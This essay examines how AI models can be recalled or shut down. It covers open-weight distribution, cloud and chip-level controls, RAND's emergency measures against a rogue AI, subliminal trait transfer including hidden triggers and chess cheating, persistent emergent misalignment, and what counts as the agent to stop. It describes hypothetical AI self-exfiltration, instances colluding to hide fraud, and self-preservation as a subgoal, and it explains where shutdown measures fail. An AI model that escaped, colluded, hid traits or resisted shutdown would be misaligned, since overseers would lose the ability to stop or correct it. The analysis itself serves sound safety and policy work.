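A larger case began in May 2025, when Civitai, a site for sharing AI image models, announced that it would ban models designed to imitate real people. People had used such models to make pornography of others without their consent, and payment companies had pressured the site. Civitai gave the original uploaders a short time before removing the models. Its users organised an archive on the chat service Discord and moved over 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI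 Models of Real People*.

Advance notice helps when a company retires an ordinary product, because customers need time to switch. For a downloadable model, notice also gives people time to save it. Microsoft gave no notice and still lost control within hours, so secrecy might not have made Civitai's ban work. But the payment companies did change what a large site offered without finding anyone who had downloaded the models. Similar pressure on Hugging Face might have led it to remove the second collection too, at least from public view.

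### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

The difficulty of recalling a model matters more as open-weight models become more capable. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days, using an index that combines many tests. He took the score of each open-weight model and looked for the first day on which a publicly available closed model had matched or beaten it. On December 3, 2026, the results were:

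| Model | Score | First closed model at that level | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model | 337 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo, the best open-weight model from the US | 323 | Claude Fable 5 | 177 |

The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. Companies may have reached these levels earlier with private models, so the gap to the best existing models could be larger.

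Other measures give somewhat longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated a gap of about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, was six or seven months behind closed models in hacking and related skills.

The size of the gap suggests how long withdrawing a closed model can keep an ability from the public. Raschka had to go forward to Fable 5.1 to find a match for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which implies that Kimi K3.1 Pro had a higher overall score than Fable 5. An order to withdraw Fable 5 today would therefore leave a model with a higher overall score free to download. The order might still remove some hacking ability, since the gap in that ability is wider. Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla,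 which promotes open AI, made a similar point about the June suspension in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*. He noted that Chinese companies released two strong open-weight models around the same time, but accepted that they might not equal Mythos and that a restriction could buy time.

### What could still stop people from running released weights

404 Media concluded that WizardLM-2 could effectively never be removed from the internet. This is almost certainly true of the files. But a file does nothing until somebody runs it, so overseers who can't erase the copies might still stop most of their use. They could try to restrict the chips and other hardware needed to run the model, or work through the companies that rent out that hardware.

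#### Scarce hardware

A large model needs expensive machines. Kimi K3 consists mostly of 896 "experts", which are groups of weights. It uses only 16 of them for each token, but different tokens need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory. AMD's setup for trying out K3 spreads the model over eight AMD GPUs, each of which would use about 205 of its 288 gibibytes of memory for the weights and one very long conversation. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) quotes Moonshot's recommendation of 64 or more processors. Even Moonshot ran short of machines and stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it announced K3, as Krywko reported in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race* (2026).

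Very few people have such machines at home, but anyone with enough money can rent them. In its listing *Kimi K3*, the rental company Vast.ai offers the model on eight GPUs and mentions compressed versions that use one or two bits for most weights. At two bits each, 2.8 trillion weights need about 700 gigabytes, less than half the original size, though this much compression may make the answers worse. Smaller models need far less. In November 2026, Willison wrote about running Qwen 3.8, which has 27 billion weights, on a laptop.

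So the need for hardware mainly stops individuals from running the largest models, and does little to stop companies, governments or well-funded criminals. Governments can make chips scarcer through export controls, but that affects every other use of the chips. Export controls may even encourage open releases. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution whom Krywko interviewed, said that American limits on chip exports make releasing weights more attractive to Chinese companies, because other firms then run the models on their own hardware.

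#### Hosts and cloud companies

The companies that run K3 for other people could also refuse to. If the main cloud firms agreed to stop serving a model, most people who use it through an app or API would lose access, probably within hours. This would be a real reduction in use, because a few large providers can serve far more people than thousands of hobbyists can.

Customers who rent machines and load the weights themselves are harder to stop. The cloud firm would have to recognise the model, and the weights no longer match a known file hash once someone compresses or fine-tunes them. To do better, the firm would have to inspect what customers run, including confidential work unrelated to the model. People could still run the model in private data centres or with providers in countries that don't take part. Businesses that had built products on the model would lose them, although they had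 done nothing wrong.

Governments could force providers to refuse. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relays an Axios report that American officials considered putting several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist. Listing them would effectively have blocked American access to their technology without a licence. Officials also discussed milder steps, such as security warnings and limits on government purchases. By mid-October they had not blacklisted the companies, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). Even a full ban would have applied mainly to American users and firms, so someone in another country could have kept running Kimi K3.

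#### Chips that need permission

Controls built into chips could disable machines whose owners won't cooperate. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a 2024 proposal by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, for AI chips that work only with a valid operating licence. In *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, instead suggests that each data-centre chip should need a permission message from the authorities every minute, and stop if none arrives.

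A permission signal is safer than a command to stop, which someone could block to keep the chip running. Blocking the permission signal turns the chip off, but so does an ordinary network failure. An outage of more than a minute in the authority's own system could stop every chip that depended on it, including those in hospitals and banks.

Neither scheme by itself can stop only one model. The authority would give permission to a chip or its owner, and the same chip might run K3 and later a weather forecast. To stop only K3, the chip would have to identify the program it was running, which compression and fine-tuning would again make difficult. Otherwise, the authority could only turn off whole machines, which would be useful if it knew that a certain data centre was running the model and the operator refused to stop.

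Older chips would also keep working without permission. If all new data-centre chips had the control from 2027 and operators replaced a fifth of their chips each year, three fifths would still lack it after two years. Axios notes that versions of the technology exist but need better protection against tampering, and that countries would have to coordinate so that all advanced chips included it. A country that wanted to keep running a model would have a reason not to take part.

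Cloud firms could therefore sharply reduce the use of a released model, and licensed chips might one day help deal with operators who refuse to cooperate. These measures are worthwhile against a model that is dangerous mainly because many people can use it cheaply. They would do much less against a model that a single determined group could use to cause a disaster, because that group needs only one copy and one suitable machine.

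### Attempts on a global scale

The most extreme case is an AI system that copies itself around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of a government. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examined several emergency measures for RAND, an American research organisation. He chose measures that the United States might carry out quickly and alone:

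| Measure | What it could stop | What it would miss | What else it would disrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions at high altitude, whose electromagnetic pulse damages electronics | Unprotected computers and power supplies below | Shielded machines and backups | Electricity and communications; other nuclear powers might retaliate |
| Withdrawing the routes that connect the internet's main networks | Most copying and coordination between networks | Copies already in place, and routes the AI sets up itself | Banking, public safety and industry |
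| Shutting down the servers that translate website names into addresses | Most connections that rely on names, after about a day | Software that uses numerical addresses | Ordinary websites and services |
| Disconnecting major exchange points and undersea cables | Much of the high-capacity traffic | Private links, satellites and traffic within countries | Communications across whole regions |
| AI tools that hunt for copies and delete them, or use up their computing power | Copies or computing power on machines the tools can enter | Machines where the rogue AI keeps them out | The systems they enter; they might also escape control |

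The pulse from one explosion produces a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so Vermeer estimated that it would take 50 to 100 weapons to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A building with metal walls and no windows weakens the field tenfold, and data centres may be well protected. The attack might leave the AI running but cut off the power and communications people needed to fight it.

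Shutting down the 13 main name servers might not isolate an AI, because other computers store the same information and the AI could do without names altogether. These servers do look like an easier target than the physical network, since only 12 organisations run them and nine of those are American. The physical network has more than 1,000 exchange points and more than 600 active or planned undersea cables. Closing the 10 to 20 busiest exchange points and key groups of cables might disrupt most traffic, but Vermeer thinks it would be impossible to disconnect everything quickly enough to be useful.

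The internet measures might prevent a rogue AI from spreading further, but they would not erase any existing copy, such as the weights of K3 on a disk in someone's office. Of the measures listed, only the hunting tools are designed to delete copies, and Vermeer considers AI tools relatively more promising but highly speculative. A tool with enough freedom to defeat a capable AI may be too independent for people to control, and it could not search an unplugged drive.

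Vermeer deliberately left out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, and thinks they would be better when people know where the system is running. He told Hall that a local switch is "probably technically trivial" and may be enough for the incidents seen so far, but that a worldwide one is almost impossible. He also warned that companies have little incentive to use even a simple switch, because stopping a system costs them money and helps their competitors.

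His paper therefore emphasizes prevention and plans that countries agree on before a crisis. This makes a developer's decision to upload weights unusually important. Microsoft could have held back WizardLM-2 for another week to finish its test, and it would still have had the only copies to delete.

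## Whether models made from a shut-down model must stop too

Microsoft made WizardLM-2 by further training Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B. If Mistral had somehow erased every copy of Mixtral, WizardLM-2 would have kept working, because it has its own complete set of weights. An order to shut down a model therefore leaves open what should happen to models made from it. That depends partly on whether they can run without the original and partly on whether they have inherited whatever was wrong with it.

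### Five kinds of derivative

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of the models on Hugging Face, counts a model as derived if its makers took another model's weights and then trained, compressed or merged them. Using the same architecture or code is not enough. This definition leaves out distilled models, which are trained on the original's outputs and contain none of its weights. They still matter for shutdown, because they can pick up a fault from those outputs.

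| Derivative of M | Does it still run after the company deletes M? | What it carries from M |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tune | Yes | A complete set of weights that started as M's |
| Adapter | Only where a copy of M's weights survives | Nothing by itself, but all of M once loaded |
| Merged model | Yes | A share of M's weights, mixed with those of other models |
| Compressed copy | Yes | Nearly everything, at lower precision |
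| Distilled model | Yes | None of the weights, but some of the behaviour |

An adapter is a small add-on that changes how a model behaves without changing the model's own file. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the formula for the usual kind, known as LoRA:

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

*W*₀ is a block of the original weights, which stay fixed during training. Training adjusts only *B* and *A*, two thin matrices whose width *r* is the adapter's rank, and α scales their effect. If *W*₀ is 8,192 by 8,192, it contains about 67 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it contains about 131,000, or 0.2% as many. The adapter is useless without the original model's weights. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) found that most generative models on Hugging Face rely on such adapters.

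The 40 fine-tunes on the servers of M's company are full fine-tunes. If the company had stored them as adapters instead, erasing M would have stopped all 40, because every replica that serves an adapter has the original weights in memory. Nief and colleagues switched adapters on and off for individual tokens while a model was answering. A company that announces the end of M but goes on serving M's adapters still has M loaded. But a customer who has both M's weights and an adapter can add *BA* to *W*₀ once and save the result, which turns the adapter into a full fine-tune that no longer needs M.

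A shutdown order should probably treat a compressed copy of M like any other copy, because its origin remains recognisable. *Witness Overlap* (2026) presents a method for tracing a model's ancestry from its weights and tests it on three families of language models with weights rounded to 8-bit numbers. The method still identified the original model in each family and correctly distinguished parent from child in all 37 pairs.

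Merged models are harder to classify. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) describes them as averages of several parents' weights, whereas a fine-tuned model has one parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) assumes that each model has exactly one parent and that no generations are missing, so it excludes merges. If someone averages M with three other models in equal parts, M supplies a quarter of the result, and a shutdown of any of the four parents could arguably extend to the merged model. *Witness Overlap* can usually identify the family a merge belongs to, but not which models went into it. *modelDNA* (2026) describes a way to estimate the proportions from samples of the weights.

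### What a model can inherit from another's outputs

Distillation may not remove M's hidden faults, because a student trained on M's outputs sometimes learns a trait even when those outputs contain nothing about it. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Nature* published their paper in 2026.

In their best-known experiment, Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, for example by telling it to love owls, and asked it to continue lists of numbers. A filter removed the replies that broke the required format, which made up between 23% and 38% of the total according to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). Cloud and colleagues then trained a student on 10,000 of the remaining replies. The student started as a copy of the teacher's base model and never saw the instruction about owls, but after training it preferred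 owls too. Code and written reasoning could also carry a trait.

The result depended on teacher and student having the same base model. The preference for owls didn't pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, as Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Owls*. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this. In simplified form, let *d* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let *J* be the matrix that describes how the base model's outputs on the number lists respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the base model's by *Jd*. A student that starts from the same base and learns to close this gap moves its weights in the direction *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The overlap between that direction and the teacher's own change is

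*d*ᵀ*J*ᵀ*Jd* = |*Jd*|²

which is never negative. Whatever the lists contain, a small step of imitation can't take the student further from the teacher's trait, and will usually bring it a little closer. A student with a different base has a different matrix in place of *J*ᵀ, so this guarantee no longer holds.

In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that instructing the teacher model to love an animal shifts its internal activity in a particular direction, and that the student model learns a very similar shift. Other models represent the same concepts differently, so they are much less likely to learn the shift.

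Later work found that biases can also pass between models with different bases, though less often and usually much more weakly. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, trained thousands of small students on numbers from teachers biased toward particular animals. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97% of the students gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than any untreated student did, and the median rise among them was 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and had read their training text in a different order, 19% of students passed this test, with a median rise of 0.8 points, although a few still showed large rises.

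If a rival distils M into a model with a different base, that model will learn the habits plain in M's answers, but probably very little of what is hidden in them. Hidden traits are most likely to pass to models closely related to M, such as its fine-tunes and its next version, if they train on text that M wrote. A developer can also distil its own model more thoroughly than an outsider can, by training the student on the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher model to predict the outputs of a small, randomly generated neural network. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text explained 38% of the variation in those outputs, while one trained only on the text explained none.

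In the same experiments, students also acquired traits more worrying than a preference for owls. Dubiński and colleagues steered a teacher to cheat at a computer chess game, for example by overwriting the position of the pieces. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, against 10.9% for the same model without this training. In another test, the teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. The student, which had seen neither names nor French in this training, did so for 23.5% of such prompts and never for men's names. A hidden trigger like this could remain in a derivative model long after the model's makers had forgotten where their training data came from.

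Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues called it an artifact of LoRA, because it disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights and mostly disappeared when they changed the general instructions at the start of the conversation. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) partly confirmed this in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. After training on 25,800 number lists from a teacher that loved cats, a student with the smallest possible LoRA adapter named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully fine-tuned student. But full fine-tuning also passed on the trait when they used far more data, so LoRA isn't essential. This is a mild concern for M's customers, because small adapters are the cheap and popular way to fine-tune a model.

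Vo and colleagues tracked a preference for owls through a chain of ten student models. Each student was a fresh copy of the same base model, trained on numbers generated by the model before it. The original teacher mentioned owls in every test answer, the first students in 55.6% and the tenth students in 21.1%, while the base model mentioned them in none of 300. When the researchers removed the default instructions that the students had seen during training, the tenth students stopped mentioning owls, but the researchers could still detect the trait in their internal activity. The study covers only three chains, two of which were chosen because their teachers produced plenty of usable numbers. But it shows that a trait can persist through many generations of models, even if someone has deleted the model it came from.

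### Whether further training removes a fault

The owner of a full fine-tune might hope that the later training has overwritten any fault in M's weights. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether this happens with GPT-4o. They first trained the model to write insecure code without warning the user. Such training can cause what researchers call emergent misalignment, in which a model misbehaves far outside programming, for instance by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. They then trained the faulty model on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless answers.

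After the further training, the model gave almost no bad answers to the usual test questions. But when the researchers also told it to format its reply as Python code, which resembled the earlier training, it gave bad answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times the rate without that instruction. GPT-4o without any of the extra training gave none. So the further training made the fault rare, but a prompt like this could still trigger it.

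### When only the derivative is at fault

The insecure-code experiment is also an example of the reverse case, because the researchers' fine-tuning created a fault that the original GPT-4o didn't have. Nobody would need to withdraw GPT-4o to deal with it. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that emergent misalignment can appear even with a single rank-1 adapter. The fault is then entirely in the adapter, and unloading the adapter leaves exactly the original model. If one of M's 40 fine-tunes goes wrong in this way, the company can stop that one and leave M and the other 39 running.

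A customer can cause such a fault even with good data. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that learned appropriate behaviour in one setting and applied it in another where it was wrong. Their rate of misaligned answers to questions about gender equality rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Every training example was acceptable in its own setting, so checking the data before fine-tuning would not have revealed the problem.

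Sometimes the owner of a derivative model doesn't have to give it up. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that models usually master the task they are being taught before emergent misalignment appears. An owner who kept earlier checkpoints could go back to one that does the job without the emergent misalignment.

However, the number of fine-tunes that go wrong matters. If 25 of the 40 customers trained M on ordinary data and got models with the same fault, I would look for a cause in M or in the company's fine-tuning service, even if M passed every test. Stopping those 25 models wouldn't prevent the next customer from making another faulty model. The company would do better to stop offering fine-tuning of M until it understood the cause. It could keep selling the original M in the meantime.

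### Two legal tests of descent

Regulators have already had to decide when one thing in machine learning derives from another, though for purposes other than shutdown. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, has ordered companies to delete models they built with wrongly obtained data. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2021), the first such case was apparently a 2021 settlement with Everalbum, which made the photo storage app Ever. Everalbum had used its customers' photos to develop face recognition.

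The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required Everalbum to destroy all "Affected Work Product", which it defined as "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from the app's users. Everalbum had 90 days to destroy these and confirm it had done so in a statement sworn under penalty of perjury. It could keep a model if another law or a court required it to, for example as evidence, but it had to tell the FTC why and confirm the deletion once that requirement ended.

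The words "in whole or in part" set no minimum, so one customer's photo among millions would be enough. The test depends only on the model's origin, so it makes no difference whether the model works well or harms anyone. If a regulator used this wording to order the deletion of every model developed "in part using" M, the order would cover the 40 fine-tunes, every merge and every distilled model. It might also cover a model whose makers had used M to filter their training text or debug their code, though few people would call that model a descendant of M.

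The order binds only Everalbum, its successors and its staff, and anyone who acts together with them and has received notice of it. An independent firm with its own copy of a model would not obviously fall under it. Such a firm can still come under pressure to delete its models, as a case from 2026 shows. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid had given about three million user photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company. The FTC settled with OkCupid in March 2026 and had not accused Clarifai of anything, but Clarifai then deleted both the photos and the models it had trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026).

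The FTC may use this remedy less in future. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes FTC commissioner Mark Meador describing deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures".

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, such as writing technical documentation. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a firm that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider too if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The Commission's *General FAQ* says that most fine-tuning falls well below this threshold, and that a firm above it has to document only its own changes. If the firm can't find out or estimate how much computing the original took, the threshold becomes a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk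 and a third of 10²³ for others, according to the law firm Freshfields. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

Suppose M took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the threshold is 10²⁵. If each of M's 40 fine-tunes took about 0.03% as many operations as M, the same proportion as Dolphin to Qwen 2, all 40 together would take about 1.2% as many. None of them would be a new model under this test, so an order that used it would treat all 40 as M.

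The threshold was meant to settle who has to document a model, and it gives odd results for shutdown. It measures the computing used to change a model, which is a poor guide to the effect of the change. A rank-1 adapter can make a safe model misaligned with almost no computing, while a customer could use more than a third as much computing as M's original training to teach it Icelandic and leave a fault in place. The result also depends on who does the training. The law firm Orrick points out in *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) that later training by the original provider always counts as part of the same model's life. M's company could therefore double M's training and still have the same model, whereas a customer who did the same would have a new one. A distilled model with a different base falls outside the test because its maker hasn't modified M.

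### Three rules for the 40 fine-tunes

Suppose the company discovers that M helps people write malware and decides to shut it down. It tests the 40 fine-tunes on its servers and finds the same fault in 30 of them. Two other models also have the fault: F, a fine-tune that somebody made from the downloaded weights and runs privately, and D, which another firm distilled from M's answers. The company could follow any of three rules.

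| Rule | The 40 hosted fine-tunes | F, the private fine-tune | D, the distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop everything descended from M | All 40 stop | Should stop | Should stop, if learning from outputs counts as descent |
| Stop what shares the fault | 30 stop | Should stop | Should stop |
| Stop what the developer controls | All 40 stop | Continues | Continues |

#### Everything descended from M

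This rule needs no tests, and it stops models with faults that tests would miss. The main objection is that a model always remains a descendant of M, even if the fault is gone. The rule stops ten fine-tunes in which nobody has found anything wrong, one of which might be transcribing notes in a hospital. It would also stop a merge that is 5% M, and every later model made from that merge.

It would also be very hard to enforce outside the company. *modelDNA* puts the number of model repositories on Hugging Face at 2.9 million in July 2026, and cites a finding that more than 60% of models there have no parent listed. Methods that compare weights can identify many of the missing parents, since signs of ancestry often survive fine-tuning, merging and compression. But these methods need access to the weights, and they can be wrong. If a method wrongly linked one in a thousand unrelated models to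 M, running it on the whole site would produce about 2,900 false matches. It also wouldn't link D to M, because D has none of M's weights.

#### Everything that shares the fault

Stopping the 30 faulty fine-tunes and sparing the ten follows directly from the principle that a stop should cover whatever shares the fault. But it depends on the tests finding the fault. In the insecure-code experiment, Dubiński and colleagues found bad answers at a rate of 0.41% even with the right cue. If each answer is independent, a tester who collected 100 answers with that cue would have about a 66% chance of seeing no bad ones. The tester would need about 730 answers for a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad answer, or more than 29,000 for all 40 fine-tunes. A tester who didn't know the cue would need roughly ten times as many. The company also earns money from every fine-tune that passes, which gives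 it a reason not to test thoroughly.

Looking inside the models might help, as it did when Vo and colleagues found traces of the owl preference in students that no longer mentioned owls. But building that measurement required comparing the faulty teachers with the base model. If the company erases M first, it may lose the best tool for finding out which of the 40 have inherited the problem.

#### Everything the developer controls

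The third rule requires the company to stop only the models it controls, and California's vetoed bill SB 1047 took the same approach to derivatives. The company can stop all 40 fine-tunes the same day, without proving anything about their ancestry or behaviour. But F and D keep running, although both have the fault. Worse, the company can shrink its duty by giving up control. If it had moved the 40 fine-tunes to its customers' servers a month earlier, the rule would not have required it to stop any of them, even though the malware problem would have been the same.

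I think the company should first stop everything it controls, then decide what stays stopped by checking for the fault. It would pause all 40 at once, keep M's weights under lock for testing, and bring back the ten if they pass tests that include cues from M's own training. The customers who own those ten would temporarily lose their service despite having done nothing wrong, so the company should start by testing the ones that people depend on most. It can't switch off F or D, but it can tell the firm behind D and the sites that host fine-tunes of M what the fault is and how to test for it. It should share the malware prompts privately, because a public list would also show people how to misuse the models that are still running.

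## Whether the AI is the instance, the weights or something else

By testing the 40 fine-tunes for a fault, M's company can decide which models to stop without asking whether any of them is an agent, or how many agents there are. Recent work on AI identity suggests a different way to choose the unit of shutdown:

1. A shutdown should stop the agent that misbehaves.
2. An agent is whatever holds a stable set of goals.
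3. The unit of shutdown is therefore whatever shares those goals.

This argument can imply that the unit is a group of cooperating instances, rather than one instance or all copies of the weights. Suppose 300 of M's 10,000 instances are cooperating to hide a fraud and have recruited 20 instances of another company's model. The agent would then be the group of 320. Stopping one instance would leave the other 319 working on the fraud, while stopping every copy of M would interrupt 9,700 uninvolved instances and still miss the 20.

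### Thin and thick identity

Arbel and colleagues develop the second premise in most detail, although their subject is legal liability rather than shutdown. They distinguish between "thin" and "thick" identity. Thin identity connects an AI's action to a human, much as banks must identify their customers. Thick identity connects the action to an agent, which they define as a lasting unit with a coherent set of goals. With thin identity, an overseer who needs to shut down an AI knows whom to call, but that person may not know which instances have to stop.

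To explain why goals matter, Arbel and colleagues imagine identical twins, Anna and Betty. Anna gets the blame whenever either twin does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will never deter Betty, so the law has to treat them as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as either one gets what she wants, Anna will gladly confess to everything while Betty carries on, and the law can deter them only by punishing both. Both cases involve two bodies, but the number of agents the law should count depends on what the twins want.

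Two instances of M could differ in the same way. As in the earlier two-copy calculation, it matters whether an instance's goal requires that instance to achieve the result itself. Arbel and colleagues call a goal "indexical" if only the agent's own success counts. For example, a person who wants to climb Kilimanjaro isn't satisfied when a friend climbs it.

AI companies worry that a model might "escape" by copying its weights to an outside server, but Arbel and colleagues argue that this need not be an escape by the agent. The agent may consist of the weights together with a shared memory, a conversation and a team of subagents, in which case copying the weights copies only part of it. Even if the weights were the whole agent, an agent with indexical goals might regard the copy as somebody else. They could well be right about the agent's motives, but anyone who ran the outside copy could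 still use its abilities, and the company could no longer stop it.

Arbel and colleagues accept that nobody can yet identify agents reliably by their goals. Swarms of instances form and vanish quickly, sometimes using models from several companies. A copy may have the original's weights but only part of its memory, and an agent may change piece by piece until its weights, instructions and memory are all new. Overseers can't read an agent's goals directly, and two instances may behave alike while pursuing different goals.

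Arbel and colleagues propose a legal solution called an "A-corp", a company with a human owner and AI managers that could own property, sign contracts and be sued. It could act only by presenting a digital certificate. Because the A-corp would own the money and computing power that its managers need, they would have a reason to share control only with AIs that have the same goals. A-corps whose managers shared control with other AIs would tend to run out of resources, and Arbel and colleagues expect the survivors to behave like single agents. An overseer could presumably stop such an A-corp by revoking its certificate and freezing its computing budget, whichever models it used. But the law would first have to create A-corps, and an AI with computing power from elsewhere could keep running.

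### Where an instance's goals come from

The idea that goals define an agent fits an older theory about advanced AI. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argued that survival and keeping the final goal unchanged are useful subgoals for almost any final goal. A discussion of Bostrom's later book on the website of IEET, a technology think tank, treats unchanged goals as the more important of the two for understanding superintelligent AIs. An agent that put its goals ahead of its survival might accept its own end if something else continued to pursue those goals.

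Present-day models fit the premise less well, because one instance has goals from several sources. Arbel and colleagues trace them to the training data, the rewards in later training, the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever offers the model), the user's request and the agent's surroundings. Each source reaches a different group:

| Source of the goal | What is likely to share it |
|---|---|
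| Training | All 10,000 instances of M, and probably many fine-tunes |
| System prompt | The instances in one deployment |
| User's request | One run and its subagents, including any that use other companies' models |
| A note in a shared memory | Every agent that reads the note and acts on it |

The manufacturer's purchasing agent might be trained to be generally helpful, given a rule about approved suppliers in its system prompt, and told by its user to buy 1,000 pumps. It therefore belongs to three groups of different sizes, each of which shares some of its goals. An overseer who wants to stop "whatever shares those goals" first has to decide which goal caused the trouble. That already means looking for where the fault lies, and the idea of an agent adds very little to the search.

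The word "stable" is also a problem. A model's behaviour can change a great deal with its context, so some instances may have no goals that last beyond the current request. Under the second premise, those instances wouldn't be agents, but they could still delete a customer's files.

Developers know which instances they rewarded together, which gives them evidence about shared goals that outsiders lack. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* describes two separate instances of GPT that solve different parts of a maths problem and receive a reward only if their combined work succeeds. It also describes Claude and GPT, which have different weights, taking turns in a conversation while the training treats them as a single player with a shared reward. If rewards shape goals, Claude and GPT might then have more similar goals than two copies of Claude that trained on unrelated tasks.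 A developer could use its training records to choose which instances to test first for shared goals.

### Conversations, weights and aspen trees

Other writers start from what users talk to, or from what a model would regard as itself. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) lists four candidates that the philosopher David Chalmers considers: the model, the hardware that runs it, a virtual instance spread over several machines, and a "thread" made of a sequence of steps.

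In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers argues that users talk to virtual entities, each bound to the memory thread of a conversation. He describes them as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which leaves open whether they have real minds. Chalmers has compared such an entity to an online shopping cart, which remains the same cart while machines in different places handle it. He also draws parallels with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have one set of memories at work and another at home.

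If Chalmers is right, M's company is running about 10,000 quasi-agents. Clearing one replica need not end any of them, because their conversations can continue elsewhere. His view is harder to apply when a conversation changes models, as when Opus 4.8 takes over from Fable 5. If the memory thread alone defines the agent, Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 and the agents would continue in Opus 4.8, despite running on different weights. If the weights matter too, one conversation may contain two agents. Congdon finds the question of where the agent is located reasonably interesting but a dead end.

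*On Deprecations* (Tessera and Janus, 2025), a paper from Anima Labs, gives the weights at least as much importance as the conversation. It compares three things a model might identify with: a forward pass (the computation that produces one token), an instance and the weights. A forward pass is too brief to identify with, and models rarely describe themselves that way. An instance has continuity over a whole conversation. But instances can't exist without the weights, which also carry the model's name and tendencies and are what training changes. Tessera and Janus think this is why a model that reasons about its own future often has its weights in mind.

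Tessera and Janus aim to stop companies from deprecating models, which they define as ending public access even if the company keeps the weights. They think this is more serious than the end of a conversation, because nobody can start another with that model, but they don't equate it with a person's death. They also don't accept a newer model of the same family as a continuation, since the changes between generations are often large. They add that stored weights don't preserve a model's relationships with its users, who find other tools while it is unavailable.

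One difficulty with treating the weights as the agent is that training produces many sets of weights. If each set were a separate agent, M's company would have ended one every time it saved a new checkpoint. Tessera and Janus reply that the state of one checkpoint continues into the next, and that abandoned training branches have had little contact with the outside world, while a released model has had a great deal. However, this reply makes the loss of a model depend on its connections with people, and users could value those connections just as much if the model had no goals or sense of self. It is therefore a better argument for keeping a service open than for treating the weights as the agent.

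In *The Pando Problem* (2025), the AI safety researcher Kulveit doubts that there is a single right answer. Pando is a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees in Utah that share one root system. Cutting down one tree leaves the rest standing, so each tree is in some sense an individual, but in another sense the whole grove is one organism. For AI, Kulveit considers several candidates for the individual, including a single conversation, all conversations with the same weights, a model family that keeps its name and character through updates, and even a loose collective of all AIs with similar training.

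Kulveit also separates a model's character, such as the "Claude" that users recognise, from the underlying system that predicts text. The same weights can produce more than one character. With enough examples, somebody could probably train different weights to produce the same character. Kulveit compares this to a tulku, a lama whom Tibetan Buddhists recognise as the reincarnation of an earlier one and raise accordingly. So if the agent is the character, it could outlast all its original weights.

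| If the agent is | To end it, overseers must | It could survive through |
|---|---|---|
| A conversation thread | End the run and erase its context | A transcript on a customer's computer |
| The weights | Erase every copy | One forgotten backup |
| A character | Stop every model that produces it | Saved conversations and another base model |
| A group with shared goals | Stop all its members, whatever models they use | A member that can recruit others |

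Kulveit advises researchers to check whether a safety plan still works under different notions of the AI's self, including the possibility that the AI has no self. He suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making them fence. A real fight is hard because the part of the brain that controls one hand has too much information about the other. A company that uses one instance of M to watch another could have a similar problem.

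### How models behave when a shutdown threatens them

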